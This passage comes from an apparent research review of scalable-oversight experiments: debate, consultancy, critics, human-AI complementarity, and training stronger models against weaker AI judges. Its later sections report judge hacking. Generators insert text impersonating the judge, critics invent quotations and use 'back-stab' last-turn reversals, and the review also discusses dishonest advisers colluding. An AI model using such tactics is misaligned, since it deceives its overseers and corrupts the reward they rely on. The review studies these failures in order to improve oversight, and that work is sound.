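In a consultancy, the judge's probabilities of believing a truthful adviser (*p*⊤) and a lying one (*p*⊥) come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. In a debate between identical debaters who write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater counts as the adviser, so *p*⊥ is 1 − *p*⊤.

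The COVID-19 results fit into this measure if the share of sessions in which judges ended on a given side takes the place of a probability:

| Arrangement | Judges believe a truthful adviser | Judges believe a lying adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

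By this measure, debate rewards honesty about three times as strongly as consultancy does, even though a reliable single adviser would have led to more right answers. Someone who already has good grounds to trust a model can follow its advice, but someone who is training a model and doesn't know whether it will be honest should care more about how strongly the method rewards honesty.

Even when the average result is positive, lying can be the winning strategy on many questions. In the debates about COVID-19, the false side won 30% of the time. A model that could predict when the false side would win would learn to lie in those debates and tell the truth in the rest.

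In their own small experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as advisers. Debate had the highest score difference. A single argument that the judge could not question did no better than rewarding the adviser for agreeing with whatever the judge already believed. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, did worse still, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more opportunity to manipulate the judge. The number of turns made no significant difference. The judge was one small model, and people may be harder to persuade. The method also relies on advisers that can convincingly act honest or dishonest when asked.

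### Advisers that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, think that fixed opposition is part of the problem, because it rewards advisers for persuading the judge even when they could tell the other side is right. In their protocol, two models that have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. When they agree or run out of turns, a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

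The test used three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA, whose questions scientists from other fields usually can't answer even with half an hour and Google. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The experiments covered only questions on which the two models disagreed at first and one was right. A judge who cannot follow either argument picks the right one about half the time, and in a standard debate neither side ever concedes, so she ends up near 50%. If the models can change their minds, her accuracy is roughly

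*P*(both end right) + *q* × *P*(still disagree),

where *q* is her chance of choosing correctly between them. Suppose that in 100 such disputes, both models settle on the right answer in 50 and on the wrong one in 25, and remain divided on 25. A judge who accepts every agreement and tosses a coin for the rest is right about 62 times.

These invented numbers come close to the real result even with a judge who has no ability. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the models usually agree, accuracy depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge. The judges may have done more than guess at random, but the protocol's main effect is to improve the advisers' joint answer. The judge then defers to that answer, which is reasonable if she has good reason to think the advisers are trying to find the truth.

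Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers act in good faith. They acknowledge that disagreement resolution is vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest, and they consider debate about equally vulnerable. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, however. A dishonest adviser can refuse to concede while its honest partner, which is supposed to keep an open mind, gives way. Two dishonest advisers can stage a short disagreement and then agree on the false answer, and agreement is what the protocol calls for. In a debate, colluding advisers would have to argue worse than they could to mislead the judge, and a test with known answers might expose that.

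## When judges check an assistant's claim and when they take its word

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether she checked what her assistant told her or simply believed it. The experiments in this section better distinguish the two. The first is a study in which people seemed to oversee a chatbot well.

### People with an unreliable chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to try a version of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, the story questions that the debate studies also used. For QuALITY, the chatbot had the story, but participants had only five minutes per question, too little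 time to read about 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot were about ten points more accurate than the chatbot at its best, so they also beat the deference baseline. In their notes, they described a good deal of checking. On story questions, they asked for a quote and looked it up in the text. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or they asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between options to expose inconsistencies. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than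 its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

The experiment was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did better alone (84% and 89%) than the chatbot. Sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant skill, but removing these two also made it harder to observe cases where the help was useless. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which habits worked. An overseer of a system that outperforms every expert would have no such feedback, although accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of this experiment.

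Confidence rose more than accuracy. On exam questions, average confidence went from 54% without the chatbot to 80% with it, while accuracy with it was 75%. When the combined vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants didn't know enough to check false claims that sounded plausible, so they accepted them.

### Knowledge the chatbot lacked

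On the exam questions, people could have beaten the chatbot without evaluating anything it wrote, by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that part of the gain came from this strategy.

Participants who answered an exam question correctly had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. People probably ask more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that questioning the chatbot was useless. But if questioning it had been the main source of the gain, we would expect higher accuracy after longer conversations than the study found.

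A rough calculation shows how accurate participants could be if they simply deferred to the chatbot whenever they didn't know the answer. Suppose a participant knows the answer to some questions for certain and guesses among the four options on the rest. To be right 57.2% of the time alone, she has to know about 43% of the answers. If she defers to the chatbot on the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, she gets about 76% right. People with the chatbot got 75.4%. Real participants can't always tell which answers they know, and the chatbot was probably less accurate on the questions they found hard. Deferring alone would therefore probably have produced a lower score, and some checking may have made up the difference.

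This strategy works because people and the chatbot know different things, and it helps less as models improve. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same participant would raise accuracy only to about 97%. On questions outside her knowledge, where she most needs to judge better, she adopts the chatbot's verdict.

Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the story questions. Participants had not read the stories, so they had no knowledge of their own to contribute, but they could look up quotes. Their ten-point advantage over the chatbot is therefore better evidence that they judged its answers.

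### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. The model's answers were right 75% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the study, describes the first experiment in detail. In it, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the answer GPT-3.5 gave when the researchers asked it directly.

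When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly one of each participant's four questions wrongly. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right (37.5%), compared with about 82% of the others. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining what it told them in different replies. So on about a fifth of the 192 questions, participants overruled the model through something like real oversight.

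Half the participants first read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. In an unplanned analysis, this group did better than the other on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

Participants in the main experiment had better conditions for checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

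People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Again, neither group did better than if they had always believed the model. In the first of two waves of participants, the guidance made people slightly but significantly worse. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% of the questions it suggested asking would help a non-expert find the right answer.

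In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. One participant who became more convinced of a wrong answer found nothing that specifically disputed it and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs.

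A judge can reasonably become more confident in an answer when she searches for evidence against it and finds none. Suppose she thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If she finds nothing against it, she should be about 79% confident. But she should abandon the wrong answers she does expose, so her average confidence across many wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have treated the lack of a contradiction, or support for some minor claim, as stronger evidence than it was.

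Recchia and colleagues caution against generalizing their null results to AI-assisted oversight beyond the simple protocols and settings they tested. They did not test multi-turn debates, all the questions had only two possible answers, and the guidance was mediocre. Confirmation bias may also be weaker when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to evaluate. But they note that the bias could arise even when the judge isn't shown an answer first. For example, an overseer deciding whether a generally reliable model is telling the truth about its own goals may already lean toward believing it.

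### A critic whose objections the judge checks

A judge who finds no contradiction on her own might do better with a critic that looks for one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with models in every role. A *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it. A *critic*, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The judge can see the whole task, so the critic can't quote anything hidden from the judge. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

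The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring the rule behind a few example grids. For both, a program can check whether a solution is right.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which penalizes a judge that gives the same verdict every time. For the verdict "wrong", *precision* is the share of solutions the judge calls wrong that really are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong solutions that it calls wrong. F1 combines them as

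F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that approves 60 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 75%, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

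The table shows results for the five model pairings. For the last two columns, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
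| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

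In the three pairings that benefited, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Useful objections gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the code fails or a grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer instead of a critic did not produce the same gain.

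Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings and two of them didn't benefit. In those two, the critic was better than the judge alone by less than a point or not at all.

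The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the last two rows of the table, judges checked less when a critic was present and treated its opinion as testimony to summarize. A judge that stops checking after hearing from a critic is like the developers in an earlier study who concentrated on the lines an AI review had flagged.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings is also a small sample, and only the more capable models benefited. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and recommend testing for both before using a critic to label training data.

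The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. They could have come this close by checking the critic's objections and finding most of them sound, or by copying its verdicts. The transcripts suggest that they checked. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution, which left the judge with no objection to check.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labeling solutions, one independent critique therefore worked as well as a longer exchange and took less computation. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't include.

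### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, developers can accept the AI's verdict where it is reliable and ask a person about the rest. Researchers call people and AI systems *complementary* if combining their verdicts works better than relying on either alone.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, some accurate and some inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings in that majority.

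The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

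Later studies with a wider range of tasks found less to gain from combining human and AI verdicts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining them by confidence was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even knowing exactly when to ask a person could have added at most 8.9 points.

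In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues compared people with a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on safety-related judgments, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or a model is being deceptive. Across 3,957 items, majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing whichever was right on each item would give 78.0% accuracy. People's errors overlapped less with a model's than the errors of two companies' models overlapped with each other, which suggests that a person adds more to a panel than another model does.

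In practice, the researchers could capture almost none of that potential. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. One reason is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

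### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also gave people help with the sentences the fact-checker had been unsure about. They divided raters among ten conditions. Some raters got no help, and others saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

One group of raters saw search results, quotes from web pages, the fact-checker's reasoning and its verdict, but not its confidence. When the verdict was right, these raters were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Jain and colleagues call this *over-reliance*, and it appeared whenever raters saw a verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score. The instructions had warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading.

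Of the kinds of help tested, only search results and quotes shown by themselves raised overall accuracy. Raters were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. This fits the results of the story experiments, since a rater can read a quote and decide for herself what it shows. She still relies on the assistant to search well and not leave out a source that contradicts the others, which matters more if the assistant is trying to mislead her.

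Raters shown two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts did not over-rely on either, but did no better than raters without help. The write-ups contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them.

When raters saw evidence, their majority votes on the doubtful sentences were right 84.5% of the time, and combining those votes with the AI's other verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall. But some of these raters had practiced in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, raters without help were much better than at the start, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse. An assistant that helps beginners can therefore make more experienced raters less accurate.

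### Scoring the judge on the assistant's mistakes

To find out whether help has improved a judge's judgment or only changed how much she trusts the assistant, an experimenter can split the questions by whether the assistant was right. Let *q*₁ be the judge's accuracy on questions the assistant got right, and *q*₀ her accuracy on those it got wrong. Better judgment should raise *q*₁ without lowering *q*₀. If the help only makes her more trusting, *q*₁ rises and *q*₀ falls, but her overall accuracy can still go up if the assistant is usually right.

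Shi and colleagues measured raters' accuracy under two kinds of AI assistance, both overall and on questions the model had got wrong. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, the AI split the task into parts and answered those it was confident about, and raters could edit its answers and fill in the rest. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with divided tasks. Overall accuracy fell slightly with candidate answers, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but rose to 64.5% with divided tasks, so an experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that dividing tasks helped. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks.

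We can estimate how much of such a change is due to trust alone. Suppose help only makes the judge adopt the assistant's answer on a random share *d* of questions. Then *q*₁ rises to *q*₁ + *d*(1 − *q*₁), and *q*₀ falls to (1 − *d*)*q*₀. We can calculate *d* from the rise in *q*₁ and use it to predict the fall in *q*₀.

| Help | Assistant right: alone → with help | Assistant wrong: alone → with help | Assistant wrong: predicted from trust alone |
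|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotes (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% | 44% |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 25% |
| Divided tasks (Shi and colleagues) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 18% |

Raters given quotes did far better when the assistant was wrong than trust alone would predict, so the quotes must have improved their judgment. For the other two kinds of help, trust would explain most of the change. The calculation for these two is rough because the figures describe votes by three people. Shi and colleagues also caution that comparisons between their conditions don't prove that the help caused the difference.

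People can also adopt a model's mistake without meaning to defer to it. The raters who saw three candidate answers didn't know which was the model's first choice. In a set of questions about deception, when that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one. The raters seem to have found the model's wrong answer convincing.

A judge's score on the assistant's mistakes has to be read together with her score on its correct answers, because a judge who rejects everything would catch every mistake. The experimenter should also record the assistant's answer before the judge sees it, as Recchia and colleagues did. A judge's questions can change a chatbot's answer, so counting only the mistakes that remain at the end of the conversation would leave out those she got it to correct.

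Jain and colleagues note that their fact-checker may sometimes have found the right sources but reached the wrong verdict, so a rater who relied on those sources was not necessarily relying on a mistake.

Measuring *q*₀ takes more questions as assistants improve. With 200 of the assistant's mistakes, an experimenter can estimate it to within about 7 percentage points. An assistant that is wrong a quarter of the time, like those Recchia and colleagues used, makes that many mistakes in 800 questions, but one that is wrong 5% of the time needs 4,000, and experts have to know the answer to every question. Planting mistakes would reduce the number of questions needed, but a judge who sees mistakes often may become more suspicious than she would be in ordinary use, and planted mistakes may be easier to notice than the assistant's own.

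## Training a stronger model against a weaker judge helped by a critic

Almost all the experiments so far measured judges on arguments from models that were not learning from the verdicts. Training is a harder test, because the model changes its answers to suit the judge. Mistakes that the judge overlooks may be too rare to matter in a test on fixed answers, but training makes them more common, as with the code critics and proof verifiers.

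Suppose a model solves math problems carefully and gets 70% right. A weaker model judges the solutions and accepts 90% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones, so it approves 67.5% of them and 88.5% of its verdicts are correct. Occasionally the first model bluffs by skipping the hard part and stating the result with great confidence. Only 50% of the bluffs are right, but the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, so it approves 92.5% of them. Training therefore favors bluffing. If the model comes to bluff on every problem, its reward rises while its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, and the same judge is correct only 52.5% of the time.

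Reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors is called *judge hacking*. A critic might prevent it by pointing out what a bluff skips. But the critic also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it may learn to exploit the judge's errors too.

One early response was to train the judge too. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI described *prover-verifier games*, in which a small verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions to school math problems from incorrect ones. A larger model learned to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or incorrect ones that would fool it. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time found the correct solutions easier to check. But the method needs known answers, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most need help.

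### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, left the judge unchanged and trained the critic instead. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts supply the reward. A *generator* writes a solution to a math problem, a critic comments on it, and the judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right.

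The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A single model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back from training. The larger model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Using a weaker judge to train a stronger model imitates a plan in which developers use a trusted older model to train its successor.

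The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The problems resembled those of a selective American high-school competition. The researchers knew the answers and used them to measure progress. They used the answers as a reward in only one run, a comparison that estimated the best achievable result.

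| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training against known answers. This two-point gain comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the gain, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

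### Whether the verdicts stay informative

Without a critic, the generator learned to hack the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked and then fell, while reward kept rising.

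To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let *TP* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts carry no information about which solutions are right, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Like macro-F1, it penalizes a judge that accepts nearly everything, as an invented example with 75 right solutions out of 100 shows:

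| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 68 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 7 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Share of solutions accepted | 75% | 97% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 86% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The late judge is still right about three quarters of the time, but its approval says little about any particular solution.

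In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points. Kenton and colleagues had the answers, so they could see when accuracy started to fall. Developers who rely on an AI judge because nobody has the answers could not compute accuracy or MCC. They would see only the reward going up, and would probably train past the best version of the model without noticing.

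Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions.

Judge hacking also seems to transfer easily between problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking appeared sooner, and the model trained on known answers overfitted much more than the one trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. The model could then learn a trick from the few problems where it works and use it on all the others.

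### The critic's tricks and the word limit

In early experiments, critiques grew much longer during training, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge favored long text regardless of its content. The researchers then penalized critiques above a word limit, trying limits of 50, 100 and 150. Training went similarly at all three, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

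A critic limited to 100 words can name a skipped step but may not be able to explain a subtle error to a judge that doesn't see it. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players, and they want to find restrictions that interfere less with what a critic can express.

Even with a word limit, the critic was not impartial. Its instructions told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, and it behaved the same way when instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. It convinced the judge by pointing out real gaps in the reasoning. It also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, such as whether the numbers were real or complex, and this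 occasionally won it a few of the eight verdicts.

Reward overrode instructions in the generator too, with better results. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes revealing this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it reached roughly the same peak accuracy as a normally instructed model. As the researchers say, this is encouraging but mild evidence, because a model that had learned bad aims in earlier training might not drop them as easily as an instruction.

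A further experiment used the known answers to test what was limiting the critic. When the researchers rewarded the critic for its own verdict on a solution, it learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. So the critic could assess a solution correctly and still have trouble getting the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its verdict.

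### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could hardly solve a problem by itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. Hacking appeared sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator write a rebuttal to the critique helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

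With the stronger judge, the rebuttal added nothing. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals when judges labeled fixed solutions. A rebuttal may therefore be most useful when the judge can't check a critique alone.

The debaters' arguments were less reassuring than the accuracy. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, with phrases in bold and capital letters. The generator replied with accusations in the same style. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when it saw a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call the improved accuracy a tentative point in favor of longer debates, but say the behavior was not what they had hoped.

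### Verdicts on final answers

In all these runs, the judge decided whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The results are therefore evidence that a critic can slow judge hacking, but they don't test how well a judge approves reasoning steps.

The rule also made the judge's job harder. If the critic shows that the third step of a solution is wrong, a judge grading the steps can reject the solution, but a judge grading only the final answer has to consider that the answer might still be right. It may then need to solve the problem itself, which a weaker judge often can't do. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

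One experiment asked the generator to write its solution as short numbered steps, so that the judge could evaluate one small piece at a time. Without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took the generator's effort away from the mathematics. The reward still depended on the final answer, so this was not process supervision.

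Judging is also easier in mathematics. On questions about values or open-ended research, a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Higher accuracy with a misled judge

An earlier experiment with a similar design found that solutions improved but the critic also hacked the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math problems. The judge was either a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model or the same Qwen model.

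Accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on known answers. With the Qwen judge, which was almost always right from the start, the methods gave similar results.

Meanwhile the judges became worse. In the longer version of the debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". It also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a *back-stab*, in which it wrote in its opening critique that the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

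Accuracy could keep rising because training compared attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, and a harsh critic reduces the approval rate to 30% for right solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The average is then 17.5%, and a right solution still scores 12.5 points above it. The generator can learn from that difference even though the judge rejects most of its correct solutions. When the generator rather than the critic hacks the judge, wrong solutions become as likely to be approved as right ones, so the difference disappears.

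Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalizing critiques that the generator can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Length may also have contributed, since a turn could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed.

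Wells and colleagues say their evidence is thin. Their plots come from a single random seed, they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and they did no run with an untrained critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which left it little room to learn.

### Does the critic need training?

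Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, studied which parts of a debate matter. To use fewer resources, they selected among many samples from a model instead of training it. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker open model scored every pair. Picking the solution with the highest score imitates training the generator, and picking the critique that lowers the score most imitates training the critic.

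If *n* solutions are drawn at random, with replacement, from a pool of *N*, the solution ranked *k* from the bottom is the best of them with probability

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. Raising *n*, the number of draws, therefore selects more strongly for solutions the judge favors.

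The tests covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting answers using the judge alone raised approval but lowered accuracy, the pattern expected from judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the generator think longer worked better than debate.

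Optimizing the critic made almost no difference compared with using its ordinary critiques. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than having no critic.

The two results may be compatible. Selection can only pick from what Sonnet already writes, so an ordinary critic faces only tricks it has seen some version of. Over thousands of updates, a generator could learn an unusual trick that fools a fixed critic, just as it could with a fixed judge. Gould and colleagues say that their method can't show behavior learned across many questions. They also applied limited pressure and don't consider the question settled.

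### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. That could be because of the gap in strength between them, or because a weak judge is easy to fool whatever model it judges. Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems. The study paired the models with several judges in 12 combinations, none of which included a critic.

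The table shows what happened to the smaller model over 150 training steps. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Telling right from wrong | Held-out answers the judge accepted | Held-out answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
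| Qwen2.5 (3) | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

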